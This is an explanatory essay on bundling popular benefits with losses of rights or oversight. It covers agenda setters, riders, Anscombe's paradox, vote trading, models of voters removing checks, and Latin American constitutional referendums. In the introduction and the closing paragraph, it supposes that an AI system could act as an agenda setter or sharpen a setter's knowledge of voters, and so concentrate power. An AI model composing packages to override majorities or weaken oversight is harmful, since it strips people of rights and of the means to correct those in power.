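# Bundling popular benefits with losses of rights or oversight, and how AI could use it to concentrate power

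## What a package is and how it can pass measures most people oppose

Bundling means joining several measures into one proposal, called a package, that people must accept or reject as a whole. Packages are common. Legislatures pass whole budgets in a single vote, governments put long lists of constitutional amendments to a referendum with one yes-or-no question, and companies offer contracts that a customer can sign or decline but cannot edit. Most packages are harmless, and many save time.

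A more worrying kind of package combines a popular part, which most people would accept on its own, with a harmful part, which reduces people's rights or their oversight of those in power. Nobody can take one part without the other. In 2010 Turkey's governing party, the AKP, put twenty-six constitutional changes to a referendum and campaigned on a single theme, a break with the country's history of military rule. The changes also included a new way of choosing senior judges. Opposition parties and civil society groups repeatedly asked for a separate vote on each amendment, but the AKP insisted on a single yes-or-no vote, and 58 percent voted yes.

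"Harmful" here means harmful to rights or oversight. A package with a harmful part can still leave people better off on balance, and some people who vote for it may want the harmful part too.

Such packages matter most when they lead to power concentration, in which a small group, or an AI system, gains control over major decisions without effective checks. Some AI governance researchers think advanced AI could concentrate power further than any earlier technology. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme case, in which AI lets a single actor or small group disempower most people, in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Several of the routes they list involve coups, repression or economic dominance. A package attracts less attention than these because people vote for it.

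### Who writes the question, and what follows a no

Somebody has to decide which measures go into a package. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) called whoever makes the proposal the agenda setter, such as a school superintendent who draws up a budget and puts it to local voters. If no rival can offer a different budget, voters can only accept or reject the superintendent's and cannot hold out for the one they would like best. An AI system could fill the same role if it decided what went to a vote and in what combination.

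The default is what happens if the proposal fails. Romer and Rosenthal noted that the law usually sets the default, so the agenda setter can't change it, and that a worse default gives the agenda setter a greater threat. Parents who expect a no vote to close the schools will approve a budget well above the one they want. Some evidence comes from Oregon, where before 1987 a school district that lost its budget vote fell back on a spending level that was often very low or zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending, without adjustment for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the guarantee sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

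Legislators use the same pressure when they attach a rider, a provision added to a bill on another subject so that the two pass together. Since 1976 the US Congress has attached the Hyde Amendment to spending bills, which stops the Medicaid health programme from paying for most abortions. A president who objects to a rider must accept it or veto the whole bill, and vetoing a spending bill can leave the government without money.

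### Five voters and three measures

A package can pass measures that most people oppose even when the default is tolerable. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) gives an example with five voters and three measures. The paper's measures are abstract, so the labels in the table are illustrative. A plus means the voter gains from the measure, and a minus means the voter loses. "Court review" is the power of courts to strike down government actions.

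| | Cash payment | End to court review | Longer presidential term | Total | Vote on the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | + | + | + | +3 | Yes |
| Voter 2 | + | − | + | +1 | Yes |
| Voter 3 | + | + | − | +1 | Yes |
| Voter 4 | + | − | − | −1 | No |
| Voter 5 | − | − | − | −3 | No |
| Result | Passes 4–1 alone | Fails 2–3 alone | Fails 2–3 alone | | Passes 3–2 |

Voters 2 and 3 decide the outcome. Voter 2 objects to ending court review, and voter 3 objects to the longer term. Because they object to different measures, each accepts one loss for two gains and votes for the package. Without the cash payment, each would gain from one of the remaining measures and lose from the other, so neither would have a reason to prefer either answer. The two measures would then fail, because voters 4 and 5 would vote against them and outnumber voter 1.

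Nobody in this example lies, misreads the proposal or votes against their own interest. Whether the group has made a mistake depends on whether one judges the package by total welfare or by majority rule on each measure. Jones and colleagues offer a score for each. Their utility score is the average of all the pluses and minuses. With eight pluses and seven minuses, it is +1/15, so the package does slightly more good than harm. Their issue score compares the outcome on each measure with the outcome of a separate vote. The package matches the majority on one measure and contradicts it on two, which gives (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3.

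The example assumes that every measure matters equally to every voter, which is false of most real measures. Changing this assumption can change the result. If voter 2 thinks the loss of court review is three times as bad as the payment is good, voter 2's total falls to −1 and the package fails. If instead the payment is large enough to count three times for voter 4, voter 4's total rises to +1 and the package passes 4 to 1. An agenda setter who can raise the payment can therefore overcome stronger objections.

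Jones and colleagues also assume separable preferences, meaning that a person's view of one measure does not depend on whether another passes. Without this assumption, a diner who wants ham on a pizza only if there is pineapple has no clear way to vote on ham alone. They cite evidence that people's political preferences are separable more often than not, but court review and presidential terms are probably an exception. Someone might gladly give a president two more years if courts can still review the president's actions, but refuse if they can't. For that person, the package is worse than one would expect from the separate opinions in the table.

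### Overlooking and outweighing

Unlike the five voters, real voters often do not know exactly what they are voting on. The political scientist Henry Hale studied Russia's 2020 vote on a package that combined a way around Vladimir Putin's term limit with amendments on marriage and religion. He describes two ways a package can work. People may overlook the harmful part because the popular part has their attention, or they may see the harmful part and judge that the benefit outweighs it.

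Even professional lawmakers can overlook part of a package. In 2005 the West Virginia legislature passed a bill about the membership of parks and recreation boards. Most members did not realise until both houses had passed it that it contained a rider that would make English the state's official language. The governor supported the English-only movement but vetoed the bill because the state constitution limits each bill to one topic.

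The right remedy depends on whether people overlook the unpopular measure or decide that the package's benefits outweigh it. Reading a plain summary of the West Virginia bill aloud before the vote would probably have exposed the rider. A summary would not help voter 2 in the table, who already knows that the package ends court review and supports the package anyway. Voter 2 could oppose ending court review only if it were put to a separate vote.

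There is good evidence that people knowingly make this kind of trade, or at least behave as if they do. *Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik 2019) reports experiments in which representative samples of voters in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States chose between two hypothetical candidates. Svolik and his collaborators randomly gave some candidates a position that violated a democratic principle, such as replacing judges who seemed biased against the candidate's party. Such a position reduced a candidate's vote share by up to 35 percent. The reduction was smaller when the candidates differed widely on policy or when the electorate was sharply divided. In Venezuela in 2016, a majority of left-wing respondents chose a left-wing candidate who would keep a heavily biased electoral commission over a right-wing one who would appoint an independent commission. A candidate is a bundle of positions,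 so choosing one resembles accepting a package, although the alternative was a rival candidate rather than a default.

In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2022) explains such behaviour differently. People who like a policy may come to see the undemocratic act that secures it as democratic, and so never feel that they are giving anything up. This falls somewhere between overlooking the loss and judging that the policy outweighs it. He described fictional politicians to about 3,300 Americans, varying the policy and whether the politician broke democratic rules, and ran the central part of the experiment on more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies. Right-wing respondents in the United States rated rule-breaking for right-wing ends as at least as democratic as lawful conduct for left-wing ends, and the bias was equally strong on the left. Some respondents ignored the rule-breaking and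 judged only the policy, while others redefined democracy as whatever they thought was good for the country.

This makes disclosure a weaker remedy. A person can read and understand that a package ends court review, yet conclude that the courts, not the package, are undemocratic. Separate votes might also help here by removing the incentive to view the measure favorably, but that is a conjecture.

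### Bribes, small steps and separate laws

A package that includes a cash payment resembles a bribe, but a bribe is given in return for an individual's vote or favour, while the payment in a package depends on the collective result. A person can stay out of a bribe by refusing it, but voting against a package does not exempt anyone from it if it passes. If the package passes, voter 5 gets the money and loses court review despite voting no.

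Power can also shift through a series of small steps, and in recent decades this has been the more familiar danger. Svolik counted 197 occasions between 1973 and 2018 on which Freedom House, an organisation that rates countries' political freedom, downgraded a country. He classed 88 of them as takeovers by elected leaders and 46 as military coups. The takeovers tend to unfold through legal procedures over several elections, and few of the changes look like outright violations on their own. Luo and Przeworski (2023) ask how such steps can add up to catastrophe when the people they will hurt do not react in time. Part of the answer, according to *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021), is that incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition.

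Citizens could refuse any one of a series of small steps without losing a benefit, but it is hard to notice where the steps lead. The harm in a package may be obvious, but refusing it means giving up the benefit too. A government can combine the two methods by making one of its steps a package.

Measures form a package when legislators can't choose between them separately, whether they are in one bill or several. If one bill creates a cash payment and another ends court review, a legislator can vote for the payment and against the other bill, so the two are not a package even if both pass on the same afternoon. But if the payment takes effect only once the court bill passes, they are effectively a package, because legislators can't secure the payment without ending court review.

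### Why lost oversight is an unusual cost

Voters can later reverse most of the unpopular measures in a package. If they accept a new tax in exchange for better roads and come to regret it, they can elect a government that repeals the tax. But courts, elections and term limits help people correct such mistakes, so a package that weakens them can leave voters unable to undo it.

American lawyers know a version of this point from a footnote in *Carolene Products*, a 1938 case whose text the National Constitution Center reproduces. The US Supreme Court normally presumed that legislation was constitutional, but in the footnote it raised, without deciding, whether judges should look harder at laws restricting "those political processes which can ordinarily be expected to bring about repeal". Judges can defer to a legislature on an ordinary bad law because voters can get it repealed, but that reason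 no longer applies when the law itself makes it harder for voters to get laws repealed.

The problem is more acute with term limits. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, by Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, describes them as precommitments by which a political community restricts its own ability to keep a popular leader. Because the limit is meant for times when voters would like to set it aside, a yes vote won by a popular president is weak evidence that it is no longer needed. The leader who decides what goes to a vote also often benefits from the result. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warns in its *Report on Term-Limits Part I* that referendums to abolish presidential term limits are particularly dangerous because the incumbent usually calls them, directly or indirectly.

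Meanwhile the popular part may remain easy to cancel. Suppose a payment is worth 3 units a year to a voter and the loss of court review does 1 unit of harm a year, so the package looks worth accepting. If the government stops the payment after two years and the courts stay powerless for ten, the voter has gained 6 units and lost 10. The voter has also lost one of the institutions that might have forced the government to keep paying. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an extreme case in which AI has made a few people immensely powerful. Everyone else might still be rich, but only if the powerful chose to allow it, and rulers whose position was secure would have no incentive to keep serving other people's interests.

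Voters who give up a check on power may have good reasons. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, argue that checks reduce what politicians can extract from office, which makes them cheaper for a wealthy elite to bribe. Where institutions are weak, voters may sensibly prefer a strong president whom the elite cannot afford to bribe. Luo and Przeworski likewise find that for democracy to last, citizens must let more appealing incumbents gain some security in office. The danger of the trade depends a good deal on which institutions remain. Voters who lose court review but keep free elections can still elect a government that restores review, but if the package ends both, they may have no lawful way to get either back.

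## The view that accepting a package is a fair bargain

Accepting a package means putting up with something one dislikes to get something one wants, as in any bargain. The closest parallel in politics is vote trading, or logrolling, which means supporting a measure one dislikes in return for support on another that matters more. Americans also used "logrolling" for neighbours helping one another clear land and build houses. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) infer from old dictionaries that the word became a term of abuse only when people applied it to votes.

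### What people gain by trading votes

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic defence of the practice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in the chapter on Econlib titled *Simple Majority Voting*. They start from a defect in ordinary majority voting, which is that a passionate opponent and a lukewarm supporter get one vote each. If the opponent could trade something for the supporter's vote, both might be better off.

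Such trades can protect people's rights. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a proposal to deny Southern Democrats access to free radio time. It might pass in a national referendum even if hardly anyone in the majority cared much about it. But it would fail in Congress, because the minority's defenders would trade their support on other bills for votes against it.

Voters in a referendum can't make deals like this, because each has too little influence to be worth bargaining with and a secret ballot hides whether anyone has kept a promise. A package can take the place of these deals. Buchanan and Tullock call this implicit logrolling, in which a party or campaign combines policies, knowing that a voter may care enough about one of them to accept the rest.

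In the example below, three voters consider two projects. The numbers show how much each voter gains or loses.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Project B | −2 | +5 | −2 | +1 | Fails 1–2 |
| A and B together | +3 | +3 | −4 | +2 | Passes 2–1 |

Two projects fail in separate votes, even though each would do more good than harm. Both can pass if Voters 1 and 2 trade votes or an agenda setter combines the projects into one package.

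Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a township where a hundred farmers share the cost of repairing local roads. Only four or five farmers depend on each stretch, so a separate vote on each repair would fail and every road would decay. If the farmers trade votes, they can keep all the roads in use.

### What the trade costs everyone else

Now suppose each project is worth only +3 to its sponsor. Both still fail in separate votes, and voters 1 and 2 still gain by trading, though only by 1 each. The package passes 2–1, but voter 3 still loses 4, so the group loses 2 overall. The sponsors will trade whenever each project is worth more than 2 to its sponsor, but the group gains only if each is worth more than 4. If the value is between 2 and 4, a majority will pass a package that does more harm than good.

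This is Riker and Brams's objection, and it gets more serious as trading spreads. Suppose voters 2 and 3 have a pair of projects on the same terms, voters 1 and 3 have another, and every pair of voters makes its deal. Each voter gains 1 from each of two deals and loses 4 from the deal that leaves them out, so all three end up 2 worse off. A voter who refused to trade would do even worse, losing 4 instead of 2.

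Riker and Brams call this the paradox of vote trading. They conclude that occasional trades probably do good, but systematic trading can leave everyone worse off. One case they wanted to explain was the American tariff. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had argued in 1935 that legislators set out to protect a few deserving industries and ended up protecting so many that the policy no longer made sense.

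Buchanan and Tullock themselves recognized that trading votes can make people pay for bargains they had no part in. In their example, a farmer in a township of 100 needs fifty other votes to get his road repaired, so he takes into account the cost of repairing those fifty farmers' roads. The other 49 farmers pay their share without having agreed to anything, and the first farmer also pays for bargains that others make without him. The township therefore spends more on each road than the farmers along it would think worthwhile. Economists have also asked whether people should be free to buy and sell votes for money. Whether this would improve outcomes "remains debated", according to *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017).

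One way to tell good trades from bad is to ask whether the winners could compensate the losers. When each project is worth +5 to its sponsor, voters 1 and 2 gain 6 between them, so they could cover voter 3's loss of 4 and still come out ahead. When each is worth +3, they gain only 2, which is not enough. If the vote had to be unanimous, they would have to compensate voter 3, who could otherwise block the package.

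According to an introduction to his work (Essential Scholars, 2023), Buchanan held that voters can be sure a measure serves everyone only if everyone consents to it. Under any weaker rule, such as a simple or two-thirds majority, some people can impose burdens on others. But unanimity may not fully solve the problem. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in a follow-up also titled *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can occur under a unanimity rule too.

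Buchanan's argument is therefore hard to use in defense of a package that weakens rights. If voters 1 and 2 give up court review in exchange for a payment, voter 3 loses it too without having agreed, and may be the person most likely to need a court. The majority could promise to pay voter 3 compensation, but without the courts voter 3 might have no way to enforce the promise.

### Packages composed at random

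Another defence is that the average package does slightly more good than harm, even if nobody designed it with care. Jones and colleagues calculated this for random packages, in which every voter is equally likely to gain or lose from every measure. Their utility score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every voter gets the result they want on every measure and 0 means that satisfied and dissatisfied voters balance out. A voter who would have lost from a measure counts as satisfied if the package is rejected.

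For large numbers of voters (n) and measures (m), the average score is about 2/(π√(nm)). With 101 of each, that is about 0.006. Of the 10,201 pairings of a voter with a measure, the package's result suits the voter in about 5,133 on average and disappoints the voter in about 5,068. Voters therefore get what they want 50.3 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A standard calculation for separate votes on the same measures gives about 54 percent.

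The average score is above zero because voters can say no, and they tend to accept packages that are mostly good for them and reject those that are mostly bad. Splitting a package gives them more chances to do this. Jones and colleagues find that dividing it at random into k parts multiplies the average score by about √k, so four parts would roughly double it and sixteen would roughly quadruple it.

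The case for packages is stronger when people mostly agree. If there are many voters and each has a 60 percent chance of gaining from each measure, the average score rises to about 0.2. Nearly every measure would have passed on its own, so bundling them changes little and avoids many separate votes. Much ordinary budget business is probably like this.

All these figures are for random packages, and an opponent of the majority could put together one that does far worse. The figures also don't support Buchanan and Tullock's argument, because giving every measure equal weight removes the reason for trading votes. Jones and colleagues call the interaction between bundling and vote trading an open question.

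### Why a majority might want to remove a check

Vote trading explains why people might put up with losing a check on power. Acemoglu and colleagues explain why a majority might actually want to lose it. In their model most citizens are poor and a minority are rich. There is also a president, and a single legislator who stands in for the whole legislature. Both politicians care partly about money for themselves and partly about the income group they come from. Events happen in this order:

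1. Citizens vote in a referendum on whether the constitution will include checks and balances.
2. They elect the president and the legislator.
3. Everyone learns whether the rich have managed to organise themselves, which happens with probability q.
4. If the rich have organised, they offer politicians bribes in return for particular policies.
5. The president sets taxes, payments to the poor and the rich, and the sum that politicians keep for themselves. If there are checks, the legislator can then change how the two politicians divide that last sum.
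6. The policies take effect and the rich pay any bribes they owe.

The poor are the majority, so they decide the referendum, and they do best by electing politicians from their own group. Suppose taxes can raise at most 100. A president without checks will raise the full 100, keep, say, 20, and give the other 80 to the poor. The rich can't gain by bribing him, because he already has the combination of money and policy he likes best, so any favour would cost them at least as much in bribes as it was worth to them.

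With checks, the legislator would take for himself whatever the president set aside, so the president sets nothing aside and the poor receive all 100. But a president who gets nothing from office values even a small bribe highly. If he cares enough about money, the rich can get him to redirect the whole 100 to them with a bribe smaller than the 20 he would have kept without checks.

| What the poor receive | Rich not organised | Rich organised |
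|---|---|---|
| With checks | 100 | 0 |
| Without checks | 80 | 80 |

With checks, the poor receive 100 × (1 − q) on average, where q is the chance of bribery. This is less than 80 whenever q is above 0.2, and a majority will then vote to remove the checks. In general, they will do so if the chance of bribery is greater than the share of tax revenue that an unchecked president would keep.

A bribed president who cares more about the poor will leave them with more. If he left them the equivalent of 60, checks would be worth 100 − 40q, and a majority would remove the checks only if q was above 0.5. At the other extreme, if politicians cared only about money, the poor would never remove the checks, because an unchecked president would share nothing with them.

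Acemoglu and colleagues also find that removing checks becomes more attractive when the state can raise more revenue, for example from oil. If revenue doubled to 200 and the president still kept 20, the threshold for q would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. In a version of the model with different assumptions about what politicians want, greater income inequality has a similar effect. The rich benefit as they get better at bribery and q rises, but only until q passes the threshold. The majority then removes the checks, and the rich lose their influence.

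If courts are honest, the majority may prefer to keep the checks. Suppose the rich organise with probability 0.3, which is high enough for the poor to remove the checks. If judges who can't be bribed detect and prevent half of all bribery, the effective probability falls to 0.15, which is low enough that the poor do better by keeping the checks. The argument for removing checks is weakest in countries whose courts work well.

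Even where the argument succeeds, it does not justify a package. The referendum in the model is only about checks, with no popular measure attached. The poor vote to remove the checks because they expect redistribution to follow. If voters really reason this way, they will approve the removal in a separate vote, and a leader who expects this does not need a package.

### Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia

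Acemoglu and colleagues compare their model with three countries where voters approved new constitutions that strengthened the president. In Venezuela, 72 percent of those voting approved one in December 1999, a year after Hugo Chávez first won the presidency. In Ecuador, 64 percent approved Rafael Correa's constitution in September 2008, and in Bolivia, 61 percent approved Evo Morales's in January 2009.

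Ecuador fits the model well in some respects. Abdalá Bucaram won the presidency in 1996 by promising redistribution, then cut spending, and street protests drove him out within a year. Another president also abandoned the left-wing platform he was elected on, and an uprising removed him in 2005. Correa ran in the next election against what he called the "partidocracia", a ruling class of traditional parties with links to the banks and the media. He told supporters that they had won the elections "but not power".

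Correa's party ran no candidates for congress. In April 2007, 82 percent of voters backed his call for a constitutional convention. His party won 80 of the 130 seats in the convention, which began by dissolving the sitting congress. The new constitution let the president dissolve the legislature once per term, call a referendum on almost any subject and run for another consecutive term.

Venezuela had a similar history. Under a pact made in 1958, two parties shared power and took turns in office, backed by a group of rich people known as the "twelve apostles". Carlos Andrés Pérez then won the presidency and carried out free-market reforms that contradicted his campaign programme. Chávez said he wanted to end a democracy that served only "the oligarchical sectors". His constitution abolished one of the two chambers of the legislature and moved some of its powers to the president.

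In Bolivia, a popular revolt forced out President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada in 2003, and Morales won office two years later. His party lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to control the constitutional assembly, so it had to accept a two-term limit on the presidency, though it had wanted none. The new constitution also ended the supermajority requirement for confirming officials such as the ombudsman and the members of the national election court.

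These histories show that many voters had reason to think politicians would betray them, but they are weaker evidence about why the betrayals happened. A president may drop a promise because the rich have bought him or because the government has run out of money. Acemoglu and colleagues rely heavily on speeches by presidents who were asking for more power. They acknowledge that none of those speeches contains the idea that checks make a president cheaper to buy, and that their evidence does not establish the mechanism.

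The vote results don't settle it either. Each constitution was a package, so the 64 percent vote for Ecuador's doesn't show how many people would have voted separately to let the president dissolve the legislature.

Surveys give more direct evidence of what people thought about the checks themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues used a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries, which asked whether a president could ever have good enough reason to shut down congress. A quarter of respondents said yes. Those who agreed most strongly that the dominant class was the biggest obstacle to progress were 3.4 percentage points more likely to say yes than those who disagreed most strongly.

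The pattern was stronger in Bolivia, Ecuador, Nicaragua, Peru and Venezuela, the five countries that had removed congressional checks on the president. Wanting the government to reduce inequality raised support for closing congress by 11.9 points more there than elsewhere, and being outside the richest fifth of the population raised it by 6.3 points more.

This result fits the model, but there are other explanations. Venezuelans had removed their checks nine years before the survey, and some respondents may have learned to distrust congress from the president who had defeated it. The difference between income groups is also small before statistical adjustment. In the five countries, 36 percent of the poorer four-fifths accepted closing congress, compared with 34 percent of the richest fifth.

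The share of Bolivians who were satisfied or very satisfied with their democracy rose from 24 percent in 2005 to 50 percent in 2009. Acemoglu and colleagues read this as a sign that removing checks brought policy closer to what people wanted. But satisfaction had already reached 41 percent in 2007, well before Bolivians voted on the constitution, so most of the increase must have had another cause. Morales's election is an obvious candidate.

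### Whether people know what they are giving up

A bargain is fair only if people know what they are giving up. The poor in the model know how much an unchecked president will keep, how likely the rich are to organise, and what a bribed president will do. Real voters can only guess, and the president who wants the checks removed is often the one telling them how corrupt everyone else is. In the example above, a voter who thought the chance of bribery was 40 percent when it was really 10 percent would vote to remove the checks and end up worse off.

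Voters may at least recognise an undemocratic act. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) extended Svolik's earlier work on candidate choice with an experiment run in 2018. A nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans made 21,604 choices, each between two hypothetical candidates for a state legislature. Graham and Svolik assigned each candidate's party, policies and personal details at random. In some pairs, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as that the governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges from the other party.

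One to three weeks earlier, the same respondents had rated a list of political practices, and the vast majority had correctly identified these positions as undemocratic, but many voted for the candidates anyway. An undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote share by 11.7 points, from 50 percent to 38.3 percent, but by only 3.5 points in contests with the combinations of party and policy that real elections usually offer. About 13 percent of respondents were willing to punish a candidate when that meant voting against their own party. Respondents punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes than for undemocratic positions.

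Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which voters penalise a candidate for policies far from their own and for undemocratic behaviour. Voters roughly midway between two candidates see little difference in how well each one's policies suit them, so they choose the more democratic one. The width of this middle group is δ/(αd), where δ is the penalty for undemocratic behaviour, α is how much voters care about the policy and d is the distance between the candidates' positions. Doubling that distance halves the group's width.

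The experiment supports this. Graham and Svolik estimate that an undemocratic candidate would lose 12.9 points in an electorate where everyone saw little difference between the candidates' policies, but only about 3 points among those who saw the most. Likewise, a loss of rights or oversight should reduce support for a package less when the popular part is more valuable.

Hypothetical choices have no consequences for respondents, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. The day before Montana's 2017 special election for its seat in the House of Representatives, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Most of the state's registered voters vote by post and had already done so, while others went to the polls knowing what had happened. Graham and Svolik compared the two groups across precincts and found that voters crossed party lines to punish the candidate only in politically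 moderate places.

These findings give the fair-bargain view some support, because they suggest people can knowingly trade a democratic principle for a policy they want. However, each respondent saw the undemocratic position in one plain sentence alongside a handful of other facts, whereas a new constitution may contain hundreds of articles.

People may also agree less about what counts as a loss than the ratings suggest. Dolan (2025), in *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?*, reports on a study in the *British Journal of Political Science* which found that people differ in what they think democracy means, and that these views affect whether they recognise a violation and whether they excuse it. This fits Krishnarajan's evidence that people can come to see an undemocratic act as democratic when they like its result. Someone who sees no loss has not decided that the benefit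 is worth the loss, so their vote is weak evidence of whether the exchange was fair.

On the other hand, experiments with candidates may exaggerate what people would accept in a package. A Republican appalled by a Republican candidate's behaviour may still think the Democrat would be worse. In a referendum, the same person can vote against the package without putting the other party in power, which should be much easier if the default is tolerable.

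### Whether people can take the bargain back

A shopper who makes a bad bargain can go elsewhere next time. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues has only one referendum, one election and one set of policies, so the poor never get to vote on restoring the checks. This matters because an unchecked president may later start keeping more than 20.

Suppose that q is 0.3, so that the poor expect 70 with checks and receive 80 without them, a gain of 10 in each presidential term. If a later president feels secure enough to keep 60, the poor receive 40, which is 30 less than they could have expected with checks. One such term would cancel the gains from three good ones. Whether removing the checks was wise then depends on how quickly voters could restore them, which the model does not cover.

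In two of the three countries, removing some checks made it easier to remove others. Venezuela's legislature passed a law in 2004 that enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and let a simple majority confirm new ones. Five judges resigned in protest, which allowed Chávez to nominate 17. In Bolivia, a law from early 2010 authorised Morales to appoint five Supreme Court judges, ten judges of the Constitutional Tribunal and three members of the Judicial Council. He could not have made any of these appointments under the old constitution. Voters had approved both countries' new constitutions, but they did not get a separate vote on either law.

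Voters still had some control. Venezuelans rejected a further set of constitutional changes in 2007, although they agreed to abolish term limits in 2009. Elections also continued in all three countries, but a president elected to restore the checks would have had to give up powers he had just won.

The powers also pass to whoever wins the next election, and voters seem to give this too little weight. Graham and Svolik found that Republicans punished undemocratic behaviour more when the candidate was a Democrat, and that Democrats punished it more when the candidate was a Republican, to about the same degree. People who judge a power by who holds it today are likely to give up a check on it for too little in return.

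## The view that whoever composes the package can override the majority

Whoever chooses the contents of a package may want things that most voters don't. Several economists and political scientists have shown that, under certain assumptions, such a person could get nearly anything past a majority. People who defend packages as fair bargains usually don't address this power, because they take the contents as given.

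### Three unpopular measures and no popular part

The five-voter package described earlier needed a cash payment to pass. But a package can pass even when a majority opposes every measure in it, as in this example, where the labels are illustrative.

| | End to court review | Longer presidential term | President picks election officials | Vote on the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | − | + | + | Yes |
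| Voter 2 | + | − | + | Yes |
| Voter 3 | + | + | − | Yes |
| Voter 4 | − | − | − | No |
| Voter 5 | − | − | − | No |
| Result | Fails 2–3 alone | Fails 2–3 alone | Fails 2–3 alone | Passes 3–2 |

Nine of the fifteen opinions are negative, yet the package passes. Voters 4 and 5 hold six of the nine, more than they need to vote no. Voters 1, 2 and 3 hold one each, which is not enough to make any of them vote no. Voting theorists call this Anscombe's paradox, and *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) illustrates it with a similar case of five voters and three issues.

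Jones and colleagues ask how far an agenda setter could exploit this effect. Their imaginary setter has no vote, opposes the majority on every measure and knows every voter's opinion of each one. The setter sorts the measures into packages, and the voters accept or reject each package.

The issue score described earlier runs from 1, when the majority wins on every measure, to −1, when the setter does. The package in the table scores −1.

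The same method can block measures that most people want. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, seven voters decide on a package of nine measures. Seven of the measures have the support of four voters each, and nobody supports the other two. Each voter likes four measures and dislikes five, so all seven voters reject the package, including the seven measures that a majority supports.

Jones and colleagues compare this to gerrymandering, in which a party draws electoral districts so that its opponents waste their votes. The party packs some opponents into a few districts, which they win by far more than they need, and scatters the rest across districts where they narrowly lose. In the table, voters 4 and 5 are like the packed districts, and voters 1, 2 and 3 are like the districts that the opponents narrowly lose.

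The vote on a package is a poor guide to how many of its measures have majority support. If only 3 of 21 voters support a package of fifteen measures, all fifteen could still have majority support. With 31 voters and 11 measures, Jones and colleagues' formula implies that even a unanimous yes vote guarantees majority support for only two of the measures.

### One thousand simulated committees

Jones and colleagues arranged the opinions in these examples by hand. To test whether the same trick could work with real opinions, they used answers to eleven questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of American voters. The questions covered policies such as higher taxes on millionaires, a ban on assault-style weapons and a basic income of $12,000 a year. From the respondents they drew 1,000 imaginary committees, each with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and eleven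 others. For each committee, a computer searched for the division into packages that would suit the setter best.

In all 1,000 committees, the setter could get the minority's position adopted on most of the 11 measures. The number was usually 7 or 8, which gives an issue score of −3/11 or −5/11. In the worst case it was 10, and the majority got its way only on free trade agreements.

All ten wins in the worst committee came from blocking popular measures. This makes the result less alarming, because anyone who controls what comes to a vote can usually block a popular measure more simply, by never proposing it. The result would be more worrying if the wins had come from passing measures that reduce people's rights against their wishes.

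Still, if every opinion in that committee were reversed, the same packages would pass ten unpopular measures. What a setter can do therefore depends partly on whether the available measures are mostly popular or mostly unpopular.

The choice of questions probably made the setter's task easier, because a large majority is harder to split up than a small one. The survey had fifteen suitable questions, but Jones and colleagues left out the four on which people agreed most, including background checks for guns and vaccine requirements in schools. They left these four out to keep the search manageable, because eleven measures can be divided into packages in 678,570 ways and fifteen in about 1.4 billion.

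They also dropped everyone who was neutral on any of the eleven questions, which left 844 of the original 8,280 respondents. The committees were therefore made up of unusually opinionated people, and it is not obvious whether this helped or hindered the setter.

### Whether real voters fit the assumptions

Jones and colleagues give every opinion the same weight, but people may care more about what they dislike than about what they like. *All or Nothing* reports a survey experiment that used real ballot measures from the 2022 American midterm elections and varied how respondents were asked about measures with several provisions. Disliked provisions influenced people's overall view more than liked ones did, and this negativity bias was strongest on the most complex and least polarised issue.

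This kind of bias makes harmful packages harder to pass and popular ones easier to block. Voter 1 in the table, who likes two measures and dislikes one, would reject the package only if the dislike counted more than twice as much as each like. Someone who likes six measures out of eleven and dislikes five would reject it if each dislike counted more than 1.2 times as much as each like. A setter who relies on narrow margins in a large package could therefore easily fail.

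The assumption of separable preferences matters in a different way, because without it the majority's view of each measure is a poor standard for judging the result. Suppose three voters each want a different pair of three building projects, and all agree that building all three would bankrupt the town. If they vote on each project separately, every project passes 2–1 and the issue score is a perfect 1, even though the town gets the result that everyone likes least.

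*A problem with referendums* documents a real case of this kind of paradox in an internet vote. Voting on the measures one after another, or trading votes, can prevent the worst outcomes, and legislatures are better suited to both than referendums. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge the problem, mentioning a legislature that votes to hire more police but refuses, in a separate vote, to raise the taxes to pay for them.

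The assumption that people vote sincerely is safer. If preferences are separable and the only choice is yes or no, nobody gains by voting against a package they like. But this changes once voters can bargain. Voters 4 and 5 in the table each lose 3 if the package passes, while voter 1 gains only 1. They could offer voter 1 help on another bill in return for a no vote, and all three would be better off.

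The hardest condition to meet is that the setter knows everyone's opinions. Suppose the setter's information about each opinion in the table is 90 percent likely to be right, and the errors are independent. The package would then pass only about 59 percent of the time, because a single mistake about voter 1, 2 or 3 often defeats it. With 99 percent accuracy, it would pass about 94 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues point out that committee chairs already know a lot about their members' views, and that companies spend heavily to study their customers. Better predictions, perhaps from AI, would bring a setter closer to the knowledge the model assumes.

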